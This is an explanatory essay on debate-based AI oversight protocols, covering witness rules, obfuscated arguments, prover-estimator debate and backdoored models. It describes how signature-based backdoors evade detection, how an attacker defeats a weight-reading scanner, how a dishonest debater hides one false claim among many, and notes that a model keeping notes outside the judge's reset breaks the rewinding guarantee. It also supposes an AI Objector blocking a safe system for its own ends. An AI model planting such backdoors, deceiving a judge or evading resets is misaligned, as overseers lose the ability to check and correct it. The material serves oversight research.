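In classical complexity theory, one powerful prover can convince a judge of anything in PSPACE, including claims that something doesn't exist, if the judge asks random questions. But the proof works by turning the computation into algebra, so someone has to write out the whole computation first. This isn't possible when the computation relies on an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can see, such as human judgement. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover protocol works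 for every computation with an oracle.

Chen and colleagues therefore designed most of their protocols for robust computations. A computation is *ε*-robust if its result stays the same when up to a share *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover first fixes a complete list of the answers it used and shows that they lead to the claimed result. If that result is false, more than a share *ε* of the answers must be wrong, so the judge can find a wrong one by checking a random sample. The chance that *t* checks find no wrong answer is at most (1 − *ε*)ᵗ. As in random testing, about 3/*ε* checks bring that chance below 5%.

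The prover must not be able to change its list once it sees which answers the judge wants to check. One protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* prevents this with a cryptographic commitment. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on an overseer's ability to save an AI model's state and restore it later. The judge saves the state just after the model has fixed its list, asks about one entry, restores the saved state and asks about another. The restored model has no memory of the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to that question. The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

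Guan and colleagues used a small image classifier as the oracle, modelled on the judge in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment. The computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of a digit and tested whether most of its guesses matched a given answer. The largest version used 2²⁶ views, or about 67 million. The judge checked only 80 of them, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. Checking 80 was enough because the majority was so large that about 30% of the answers could be wrong without changing it. Guan and colleagues admit that in such a simple case the judge could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views.

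"No input among these *N* is dangerous" is a very different computation. If the oracle calls all *N* inputs safe, changing one answer to "dangerous" reverses the result, so *ε* has to be less than 1/*N* and the number of checks rises to about *N*. If a prover hides one dangerous input among 2²⁶, a judge who checks 80 at random has about a one in 840,000 chance of finding it. To find it with 95% probability, the judge has to check about 64 million.

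Chen and colleagues defend their assumption on the grounds that human judgement is error-prone, so a result that depends on every answer isn't very meaningful. They suggest that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority view. This makes the verdict on each input more reliable, but it doesn't reduce the work of searching for a dangerous input. If five people judge every input, there are 5*N* answers, and three wrong ones about the same input can still reverse the result. The result is therefore guaranteed to withstand only two errors out of 5*N*, and the judge needs about 2.5*N* checks.

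A claim about a rate is much less sensitive to errors. If no input is dangerous, the statement "fewer than 1% of inputs are dangerous" stays true until almost 1% of the answers are wrong, and about 300 checks are enough. Random testing needs the same number under the 3/*p* rule, so the prover gives no advantage here.

If the oracle has a suitable mathematical structure, a judge can verify with less work that none of the *N* inputs is dangerous. Chen and colleagues also have a protocol for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, in which the judge needs only one oracle answer. Two different low-degree polynomials have the same value at very few points, so a prover that uses the wrong polynomial is wrong almost everywhere, and one random check will probably expose it. Human judgements about patient messages don't come in this form. Someone could convert a finished list of *N* judgements into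 a polynomial, but would generally need the whole list to work out the polynomial's value at a random point.

Chiesa and colleagues offer another solution, in which whoever answers questions put to the oracle digitally signs each answer. A Proponent that has had all *N* inputs tested can then give the judge a short proof that it holds a validly signed "safe" for every one. The judge can check this quickly without repeating any tests, provided the signer is trustworthy. But the Proponent still needs all *N* tests run, and for a 128-bit trigger *N* is 2¹²⁸.

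## What happens if the objector must name the danger or lose?

The hospital could give this work to the Objector instead. An Objector who claims that some message makes the system leak records would have to produce that message or lose the debate. The judge would send the message to the system and read the reply. Under this witness rule, an Objector who raises a false alarm about a safe system always loses, and the judge needs about a minute instead of the Proponent's 200 hours.

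Some harms take more than one message to cause. For these, the Objector could supply a program for the judge to run, such as one that holds fifty conversations with the system and causes the leak in the last. The hospital would have to limit the running time, because otherwise the Objector could submit a program that tries every possible 128-bit opening, which would not finish before the decision was due.

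The drawback is that an Objector with a true warning also loses if it can't find the input. How much this matters depends on how often someone can know that a danger exists without knowing where it is.

### Asking which half contains it

The judge can also ask for the message in stages. Suppose patients choose from a numbered list of 1,048,576 messages, and the Objector claims that one of them causes a leak. The judge asks which half of the list contains it, then which half of that half, and so on. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, twenty answers leave a single message, which the judge then tests.

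If exactly one message is harmful and the Objector guesses, each answer has a 50% chance of being right, so the Objector reaches the harmful message with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If *k* messages on the list are harmful, the probability is *k*/2²⁰, because the guesses are equally likely to lead to any message. If none are harmful, the Objector loses however it answers.

The twenty answers contain the same information as the message's number, but asking in stages helps when the Objector knows only part of that information. Suppose it has good evidence that the harmful message is in a block of 1,024 messages that mix two languages. It can answer the first ten questions correctly but must guess the other ten, so it loses 1,023 times out of 1,024. A judge with time for 1,024 tests should stop after the tenth answer and test every remaining message. This doesn't help an Objector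 that is only guessing, because testing 1,024 messages from a block it picked at random works no better than testing any other 1,024.

The judge can also handle much longer lists. For a 128-bit trigger, the judge asks for one bit at a time and needs 128 answers. If only one trigger exists, an Objector that guesses has a chance of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ of naming it correctly.

### Keeping the claim fixed

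Debaters who argue in ordinary language can change their claims. Suppose the Objector says that long messages in mixed languages cause leaks. The Proponent tests long messages in English and Spanish, and the Objector then says it meant three languages. After the next round of tests, the Objector adds that the message must also contain medical abbreviations.

Barnes and colleagues encountered this in a debate about an iceberg with an air pocket, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater said the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so water spills over the edge. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater switched to whichever meaning suited the part under attack, and the honest debater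 struggled to explain the switch in a few hundred characters.

The proposed solution was cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the developers save a copy of the debater that its opponent can question later. The copy has no record of what happened after it was saved, so the Proponent could ask a copy of the Objector from the start of the debate how many languages the harmful message contains, and the answer couldn't depend on which tests had failed since. The Proponent could also ask several copies the same question. If the Objector had a particular message in mind, the copies should agree. If it was improvising, they will probably disagree at some point, and the Proponent can show the judge the conflicting answers.

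Even if the copies all give the same arbitrary answer, such as "two languages", they have committed to a more specific claim, and the Proponent can keep asking questions until the answers describe one message that the judge can test.

Cross-examination can work even when the witness is too long to write down. If the alleged harm appears only after a year of conversations with thousands of users, the Proponent can ask what a particular user wrote on a particular day and check that the copies' answers are consistent. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of questions where the witness for a "yes" answer may be exponentially long. Like the earlier result, this assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

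Honest copies can also disagree if the question is obscure enough, so a rule that punished every disagreement would sometimes punish honest copies. And an honest Objector that knows a danger exists but not where it is can only answer "I don't know", which is consistent but still loses under the witness rule.

### A number with factors that nobody can name

Barnes and Christiano describe a debate in which the honest side makes an existence claim and may lose even after proving it. The debate is about whether RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, has any prime factors other than itself. It does, because whoever made it multiplied two secret primes.

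The honest debater can prove this without knowing either prime. For example, if 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can run a test of this kind on RSA-2048 in a fraction of a second. In the debate, the honest side reports the result and defends the test in two steps, arguing that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies every number that fails the test is composite.

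The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but is supposed to be unable to tell which. The first split is in fact easy, because a product of two different primes always has one factor below its square root and one above. The choice becomes hard when the debaters argue only about the range below the square root, which contains just the smaller factor. The dishonest debater can split that range where both halves seem equally likely to contain it. If the honest debater could reliably choose the right half each time, it could factor RSA-2048 in about a thousand choices.

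So the honest debater can only say, "One of your steps is wrong, but I don't know which." The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works. Both claim that a flaw exists without producing it, so under the witness rule, whichever side has to object loses. The honest side fails to find a factor when the debate is about the dishonest argument, and the dishonest side fails to find a false step when it is about the honest proof.

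Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors, so failing to find a mistake in the test is much stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. The judge could also check the whole proof, since it is short. This suggests amending the witness rule so that the Objector may offer either a witness or a complete proof that the judge can check.

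The Taiwanese article *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎* ("Has RSA-2048 been cracked?") (路老闆, 2026) reports that no government, company or research team had announced a break of RSA-2048 as of 5 December 2026. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the question was in the news because Elon Musk had said he'd heard that an AI laboratory might have done it. Smaller RSA numbers were factored that autumn. Scientific American notes that anyone can confirm the factorisation of RSA-260 by dividing it by the 130-digit factor that its discoverer provided. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints both factors of a 270-digit number that Weis factored with Claude on 19 September. A laboratory that had factored RSA-2048 could likewise prove it by publishing a factor.

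### Physics arguments with one wrong step

Most arguments are harder to check than a primality test. Barnes and Christiano's human debates used questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need little mathematics but confuse most people. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

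The researchers first hired judges through an online platform, but many were inattentive or reasoned poorly. They then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave them careful judges who still needed the debaters' help.

Structured rounds and cross-examination dealt with many of the dishonest side's earlier tricks, but not with obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they were studying. Each argument was a tree of small claims, and checking all of them seemed to be the only way to find the false one. In a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. The honest side was fairly sure that an argument from Bernoulli's principle was wrong, but couldn't say where.

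One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument looks suspicious. But an expert may distrust an approach only because similar ones have gone wrong in dozens of other problems. That experience can be good evidence even if the expert can't prove it to a layperson.

These experiments show that people can construct such arguments, but they don't establish how often the arguments succeed. The researchers also hadn't systematically shown the transcripts to other experts, who might have found some of the flaws.

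### How to hide one error among a thousand claims

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for building an obfuscated argument in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim *F*. It picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false and that neither side can settle, for example that a very distant binary digit of π is 1. It then makes two claims:

*A*

*A* → *F*

The arrow means "if … then", and an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Together the two claims imply *F*, which is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false. If *A* is true, the second claim is false. So exactly one of the claims is false, and nobody in the debate knows which.

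The debater can now defend any claim *G* with two new ones, using another unsettled statement *B*:

*B* → *G*

(*B* → *G*) → *G*

If *G* is true, both claims are true. If *G* is false, only the first is false when *B* is true, and only the second is false when *B* is false. A debater who starts with one false claim and splits every claim this way for ten rounds ends up with 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

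The honest debater can truthfully say that one of the 1,024 claims is false, but can't say which. If those claims are the Proponent's safety case for a dangerous system, the witness rule lets that system pass.

Requiring both debaters to write out their full arguments in advance solves this only when the arguments are short enough to write and check. Debate was supposed to make larger arguments manageable too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single error, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn its conclusion. A later protocol builds on robustness by having the debaters attach probabilities to their claims.

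### Triggers that only their maker can find

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a learned instruction to carry out an attacker's chosen action whenever a trigger phrase appears in the input.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how an attacker can make triggers that no one else can feasibly find. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. For a fee, the company tells a customer how to change a few minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that they contain a valid signature and the model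 approves the loan.

Someone who can only query the original and altered models can't feasibly find a single application on which the two differ. Even seeing other customers' doctored applications doesn't help anyone forge a new one.

But an Objector that can read the model's code may notice the signature check. It can prove that some application sets off the backdoor, because valid signatures exist for a properly generated key, but it can't produce that application without the private key. If the judge insists on seeing the application, the Objector loses and the bank installs a model with a proven backdoor. The Objector wins if the judge accepts a complete proof instead.

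Even that amendment doesn't help with another of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, which works for two simple types of model. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the result from a clean model, even with access to all the weights and training data. An honest Objector might know about the backdoor only because it saw someone replace the random numbers. Triggers don't have to be rare, either, because Goldwasser and colleagues' method can produce a model that nobody can efficiently distinguish from a robust one, even though every input has a harmful near neighbour.

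The overseer may be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the whole training process, including the random numbers it uses, although this is much harder when the outside company also designs the training. Adding random noise to each input can also disrupt a trigger, but only if the overseer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Training the model a little further is less promising, because a signature-based backdoor can survive it.

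Researchers have had more success with ordinary backdoors. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. Their scanner extracts such examples and looks for strings that cause unusual patterns in the model's output and attention. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

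Any input that causes the harm is a witness, so an Objector doesn't need to find the attacker's original trigger. The search method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) mostly found garbled strings that had little to do with the planted triggers, but the strings' average success rate was less than 5% lower.

Attackers can adapt, though. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads part of the trigger phrase from a model's weights, without running the model. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors but failed on all 16 where the attacker had left the scanned part of the model untrained and filled it with misleading values. In the eight models where that part was filled with noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

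*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison the labels of training data can't achieve the protection that digital signatures give. The attacker's training procedure has to learn from labelled examples how to tell triggers from other inputs, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same distinction.

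In one of Kaneko's experiments, the inputs were lists of sixteen numbers, and a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all sixteen numbers, both sides stayed near 50% accuracy, so the defender couldn't recover the rule, but the attacker couldn't install it either.

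However, the defender must start with examples of triggers, and each example is already a witness. A search tool can sometimes supply them. When the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together, an existing tool found good enough examples for sets of up to eight strings but usually failed with ten. The witness rule therefore probably loses few warnings about crude backdoors but many more about backdoors whose makers planned for a search.

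### Describing a class of inputs

In 2019, Paul Christiano proposed that an adversary looking for a model's failures could describe a class of inputs instead of producing a specific input. He called these descriptions pseudo-inputs, and training a model against them is known as relaxed adversarial training.

Suppose the hospital's system leaks records whenever a message contains a prime factor of RSA-2048. Nobody can write such a message, but the Objector can describe it precisely. An engineer could send the system an ordinary message and force its internal divisibility check to report that it found a factor. If the records leak, the judge has seen what the system would do with a real factor.

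The Objector also has to show that the class isn't empty. A system that leaks records on seeing a factor of 101 other than 1 and 101 would fail the engineer's test too, but it is harmless because 101 is prime. For RSA-2048, the primality test proves that the factors exist. With the hash-function trigger described earlier, nobody can feasibly determine whether a trigger exists, so the judge would have to act on a 63% probability that the danger is real.

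A neural network may not have a separate check that an engineer can override. Latent adversarial training instead pushes the network's internal activations towards states that cause bad behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a targeted version improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. But an engineer can push activations into a state that no real input would produce, and an Objector that wants to block a safe system could present that state as evidence of danger.

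Real inputs avoid this problem, and even a rough description may be enough to find a harmful one. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. They then compare the two models' activations on a much wider range of prompts. The copy has never learned the hidden behaviour, so the activations differ most on prompts that trigger it, and somewhat less on related prompts.

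One of their models quoted Voldemort when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books. Prompts that triggered the behaviour scored about 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, while near misses scored about 3.7 above it. An Objector with this result could tell the judge to test obsessive messages about Harry Potter. This would help in the same way as ten correct answers in the halving game. Digital signatures offer no such clue, because a nearly valid signature is still invalid and doesn't help a searcher find a valid one.

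### Accusations and assurances

Computer-security researchers have a norm, often written "POC || GTFO", which roughly means "show a working attack or go away". It protects developers from invented flaws, and a working attack shows how serious a real flaw is. When the Meltdown flaw in processors became public, for example, researchers could demonstrate an attack that read another program's passwords.

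Yet security engineers often act before anyone has shown a working attack. Mozilla's developers treat browser crashes with signs of memory corruption as security flaws, because they presume that someone could exploit at least some of them with enough effort. This presumption is reasonable because attackers have exploited many similar bugs before. In 2006, cryptographers held a conference on codes that could resist quantum computers, although the best demonstration of the quantum factoring method had only factored 15 into 3 and 5. They had a proof that the method would work on a large enough machine.

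The demand for a working attack is most reasonable when the Objector makes a specific accusation. An Objector who says that mixed-language messages leak records is claiming to know something about this system, so the judge can fairly ask for a message that causes a leak. But if the Proponent says there is only a one-in-ten-million chance that any message causes a leak, the Objector can dispute that figure without naming a message, because the Proponent has made a strong claim and needs evidence for it.

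Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of comparable systems turned out to have a hidden leak, and that the hospital's tests find such a leak 99% of the time. Out of 10,000 such systems, 500 have a leak, and the tests miss five of them. The 9,500 without a leak also pass, so five of the 9,505 systems that pass have a leak, or about one in 1,900. The tests could justify a figure of one in ten million only if they missed no more than about one leak in 526,000. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* concedes that evidence-based debate won't work where a proof has to go through exponentially many cases, and the Proponent often needs such a proof when it claims that no harmful input exists.

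The Objector's general doubt applies to every system that passed the tests, so it isn't a reason to single out this one. The Proponent can weaken its claim to allow for a risk of one in 1,900, and the hospital can decide whether the system is useful enough to accept that risk. If the Objector thinks the risk is higher, it needs evidence about this system, such as a signature check in the code or a group of messages worth testing.

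## Can the debaters' probabilities settle a claim nobody can locate?

An Objector that knows a danger exists, but not where it is, loses under the witness rule. Probabilities give it another way to argue. In prover-estimator debate, the prover answers a question and splits its answer into smaller claims. The estimator, the other debater, says how likely each claim is to be true, without having to find a false one. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low.

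In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) present the protocol as a remedy for obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give the full theory in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, whose July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem. They compare the estimator to a code reviewer who can't find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely and asks for tests there.

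### Five splits and one test

Suppose patients choose from a list of 1,024 messages, and at most one of them makes the hospital's system leak records. The Objector is the prover and claims that one does. The Proponent is the estimator. It knows that about 5% of comparable systems have such a leak, so it gives the claim a probability of 5%. The debate then goes as follows:

1. The Objector says whether 5% is too low, too high or about right, and splits the list into four groups of 256.
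2. The Proponent says how likely each group is to contain the leak. It has no idea where a leak would be, so it gives each group 1.25%.
3. A random draw, using the Proponent's probabilities, produces a provisional answer for each group.
4. The Objector chooses one group, and the debaters repeat the process with groups of 64, 16, 4 and 1.
5. The judge tests the one message that is left.

The draw tests whether the Proponent's probabilities are consistent. Four groups at 1.25% add up to 5%, so the draw puts a leak somewhere in the list 5% of the time, which matches the Proponent's overall estimate. If the Proponent had given each group 10%, the draw would produce a leak 40% of the time, and an Objector that had called 5% too low would gain.

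In each round, the prover receives

*r*ᵏ · *a* · (*z* − *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the estimator gave earlier to the claim now under discussion. The value of *z* is 1 if the draw makes that claim true and 0 if it doesn't. In the last round, *z* is the judge's own finding. The prover's guess *a* is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The round number *k* counts down from 5 to 0 and *r* is normally less than 1, so the last round carries full weight and every earlier round carries less. There is also an opening reward of *r*⁶, which the prover gets if a draw with the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer. The game is zero-sum.

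By the last round, the Proponent's probability that a particular message leaks is 5% divided by 1,024, or about 0.005%. An Objector that knows which message leaks can say this is too low and earn almost 1. If the 5% figure is accurate, an Objector that guesses earns nothing on average from the later rounds, because its rare large wins balance its many tiny losses. Claiming danger at the start is also the worse choice, because "no message leaks" agrees with the opening draw 95% of the time and so earns 19 times as much.

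An Objector with partial knowledge does better here than under the witness rule. Suppose it knows that the leak is in the first group of 256 messages but not which message it is. If it picks one at random, it has a 1 in 256 chance of gaining almost 1 and otherwise loses about 0.00005. Its average gain is about 0.004, whereas under the witness rule it would lose 255 debates out of 256. Over many debates, the Proponent would learn from its losses to give more weight to the groups that a well-informed Objector chooses.

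### One false claim among ten

The estimator's job is harder when the prover has built an obfuscated argument. Suppose the prover is a dishonest Proponent that splits its safety case into ten claims, exactly one of which is false. The Objector, as the estimator, knows that the safety case is wrong, but neither debater knows which claim is false.

The Objector could give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. But if the claims were drawn independently, all ten would come out true about 35% of the time, which contradicts the Objector's view that the safety case is certainly wrong. The protocol therefore lets each probability depend on the earlier draws. The Objector gives the first claim a 1 in 10 chance of being false. If the first comes out true, it gives the second a 1 in 9 chance, and so on, until the tenth is certain to be false if the other nine were true. Each claim is still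 false 10% of the time overall, and exactly one claim always comes out false.

The Proponent must now find a mistake in these numbers. If it picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it gains nothing on average. Saying "too high" works no better. With *q* claims instead of ten, the estimator is usually off by only 1/*q*, or about 1/*q*² if the prover hides the flaw again in the next round. The same approach works against the RSA-2048 trick of splitting a range of possible factors, because the estimator can spread the chance of a factor over both halves.

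### Spreading suspicion thinly

A dishonest estimator can use the same technique against a sound argument. Suppose the system is safe. The Proponent, as prover, truthfully claims that none of the 1,024 messages leaks, and the Objector, as estimator, says that one certainly does. The Objector gives each group of 256 a 25% chance of containing the leak, each group of 64 a 6.25% chance, and each message a chance of 1 in 1,024. These numbers are consistent, so the Proponent gains nothing on average until the judge tests a message and finds it harmless, and even then the Objector loses only 1/1,024.

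This is a bare existence claim in numerical form. The Objector has said that there is a leak somewhere, and none of its individual probabilities is far enough from the truth to incur a large penalty.

Whether the Objector does better by lying depends on *r*. An honest Objector would agree that the system is safe and lose only the opening reward, *r*⁶. If *r* is ½, the Objector loses 1/64 by being honest and 1/1,024 by lying, so it should lie. If *r* is ¼, it loses only 1/4,096 by being honest, a quarter of what it loses by lying. The rules can therefore deter thinly spread suspicion, but only by making the opening reward very small.

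### How far small errors can add up

How small it has to be depends on the argument's stability, written *ρ*. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever the estimator's overall probability for each subclaim is wrong by at most *ε*, the probability of the conclusion is wrong by at most *ρε*. When *ρ* is low, small errors about the subclaims don't add up to a large error about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that *ρ* equals the fractional block sensitivity. This is calculated from every set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed together, would reverse the conclusion. Each set gets a weight of zero or more, and the sets containing any given subclaim can have a total weight of at most 1. *ρ* is the largest total weight that all the sets can have under this limit.

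They don't apply this to claims about danger, but the two values needed here follow from the definition. In the first case, the claim that one of *q* groups contains a leak is true, and the prover knows which group it is. The conclusion reverses only if the answer for that group reverses, so every set that reverses the conclusion includes that group. The total weight of these sets is therefore at most 1, and *ρ* = 1 however many groups there are.

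When the true claim is that none of the *q* groups contains a leak, reversing the answer for any single group reverses the conclusion. Each group therefore forms a set on its own and can have a weight of 1, so *ρ* = *q*.

"There is no leak here" is again an absence claim with *ρ* = *q* when it is made about an empty group, but an Objector that knows the leaking message never has to argue about that group. If the estimator understates the chance that the list contains a leak, it must understate the chance for the group with the leak by at least as much. The Objector can therefore trace the leak to a single message, with *ρ* = 1 at every split.

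Before the July 2026 correction, the definition of stability limited the errors in the estimator's conditional probabilities, which depend on how the other subclaims turned out. It now limits the overall error for each subclaim. Suppose three tests all show that a system is safe and the conclusion follows a majority vote. If the estimator gives each test a 10% chance of being wrong, whatever the others show, the majority is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. But the estimator can instead give each of the three pairs of tests a 5% chance of being wrong together. Each test is still wrong only 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong 15% of the time. The corrected definition counts this case, which gives *ρ* = 1.5.

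### What the theorem guarantees

The main result, Theorem 6.1, covers honest provers in one half and dishonest provers in the other. Let *V* be the prover's total reward, *d* the number of splits, *A*(*x*) the prover's answer to a question *x*, and *L*(*x*) the right answer. The corrected proof sets *r* to 1/*ρ*.

The first half, completeness, requires an honest prover that can split the question in a *ρ*-stable way and can answer every subclaim that comes up. Against any estimator, however powerful, its expected reward is

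E[*V*] ≥ 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1)

If either requirement fails on a share *γ* of the questions, the guarantee still covers at least a share 1 − 2*γ* of them.

The second half, soundness, covers every prover, including one that uses unstable or obfuscated arguments. For each prover there is an estimator that holds its average reward to

E[*V*] ≤ Pr[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)]/*ρ*^(*d* + 1) + *η*

where *η* is a margin of error that the designers choose. The estimator needs a circuit whose size grows in proportion to *q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/*η*², where *n* is the length of the question, and each step of the circuit may consult a copy of the prover.

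An Objector in the prover's role that claims every system is dangerous therefore earns little if most systems are safe. If 90 out of 100 are safe, it is right 10% of the time, so its average reward is at most a tenth of the honest guarantee, plus *η*. But the theorem concerns average rewards over many questions and doesn't establish who is right in any one debate. After a debate about the 1,024 messages, the hospital knows that one message is harmless and that the Proponent put the risk at 5%, but it still has to decide whether to switch the system on. An Objector that wants to block the system for its own sake may also accept a lower reward if its claim makes the hospital hesitate.

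The theorem protects against whichever debater is the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol errs on the side of safety because it rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. That is right if the prover is the Proponent, arguing for deployment. If the Objector is the prover, the protocol may reject a true warning, and a hospital that follows the result would then switch on a dangerous system.

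### The price of proving absence

With five splits into four groups each, an honest Proponent that claims absence has *ρ* = 4 and a guaranteed reward of 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096. An Objector with a known witness has *ρ* = 1, so its guaranteed reward under rules designed for its claim is 1, regardless of the list's length.

But the designers have to choose *r* before they know whether there is a leak. If they choose *r* = 1, an honest Proponent can't reliably defend a safe system. If they choose *r* = ¼, the Objector's guarantee also falls to 1/4,096, although the Objector can still earn more if the estimator makes mistakes.

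Small rewards also make estimation harder, because *η* has to be smaller than the reward at stake to distinguish an honest prover from a liar. If *η* shrinks in proportion to 1/4⁶, the term 1/*η*² grows by a factor of 4¹², or about 17 million. A judge could instead settle the question directly by testing 1,024 messages.

A longer list makes the comparison worse. With *N* messages, *N* = *q*^*d*, so the factor is *q*²*N*², which grows with the square of the list's length. Each split can't have many more groups either, because the estimator's circuit grows with 2^(3*q*), which is 4,096 for four groups but about 10¹⁸ for twenty.

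The estimator's circuit consists of AI computation, which may cost much less than the judge's time, but the judge doesn't save time either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that when the difference in reward between honesty and lying is 1/*n*, developers need about *n* debates to see a useful training signal. By that reasoning, a difference of 1/4,096 takes about 4,096 debates. The judge runs a test at the end of each debate, which makes about four times as many tests as checking the whole list would take.

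The completeness guarantee requires the Proponent to be able to answer every subclaim correctly, so it doesn't apply when the Proponent doesn't know whether a group is clean. Prover-estimator debate can reward a Proponent for having searched the list, but it doesn't remove the need to search.

### Can training find such an estimator?

The proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to build one. It starts with an estimator that gives every combination of answers the same probability, then corrects it whenever the prover could tell its probabilities from the truth. Making these corrections requires knowing the right answers, which could take exponential time to find. Developers would instead have to train an estimator and hope that it learns something similar.

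The theory also requires the estimator to adapt to the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times in training after each prover update, so that the prover always learns from debates against an opponent that has adjusted to it.

The experiments in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) didn't produce the behaviour that the theory predicts. The agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, or both sides settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium don't ensure that gradient-based training reaches that equilibrium. If the estimator gives similar probabilities to true and false warnings, the Objector has little incentive to raise true warnings rather than false ones.

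A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the prover can locate a flaw and the estimator can't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models with the same heuristics, and that the estimator should have access to the prover's thoughts or context. The guarantee may fail if the prover is a stronger or very different model.

Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 messages on the list leaks, and a dishonest Proponent knows which one but claims that none does. The Objector, as estimator, knows that there is a leak but not where, so it gives each message a 1,023/1,024 chance of being harmless. The Proponent steers the debate to a harmless message, says that this probability is too low, and earns 1/1,024. With *r* = ¼, an honest Proponent with a safe system is guaranteed only a quarter of that.

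The theorem avoids this by letting the estimator consult copies of the prover. If the copies always steer towards the same group, the estimator can learn that this group is probably clean. A Proponent that learned a backdoor's location from an outside attacker would be much harder to deal with, unless the developers gave the estimator the same information.

### A warning without a location

In the earlier example, the system leaks records when a message contains a prime factor of RSA-2048. The Objector can't name such a message, but it may split the claim that one exists in any way it likes, and it needs only one stable way to do so.

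The Objector could claim that RSA-2048 fails a primality test for at least one starting number. One failed calculation is a witness for this claim, so *ρ* = 1. The Objector must also prove that every number that fails the test is composite. Splitting this proof into steps would make it as unstable as an absence claim, because every step has to be right. But the proof is short enough for the judge to check as a whole, so the debaters don't need to split it or rely on its stability. The Objector can therefore win without naming a factor.

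Most evidence about AI systems is less tidy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply many tests, so that its conclusion still holds if the estimator doubts any one of them. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes wondered whether the honest side in OpenAI's physics debates could have won by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes prover-estimator debate as progress on obfuscated arguments. Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether such arguments are a problem. She also thought the paper's title was a bit misleading, because the protocol doesn't solve the examples that she and Christiano first published. She read the 2025 definition of stability as excluding any argument where errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step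 to be right. The corrected theorem allows such arguments, but the guaranteed reward shrinks with every split.

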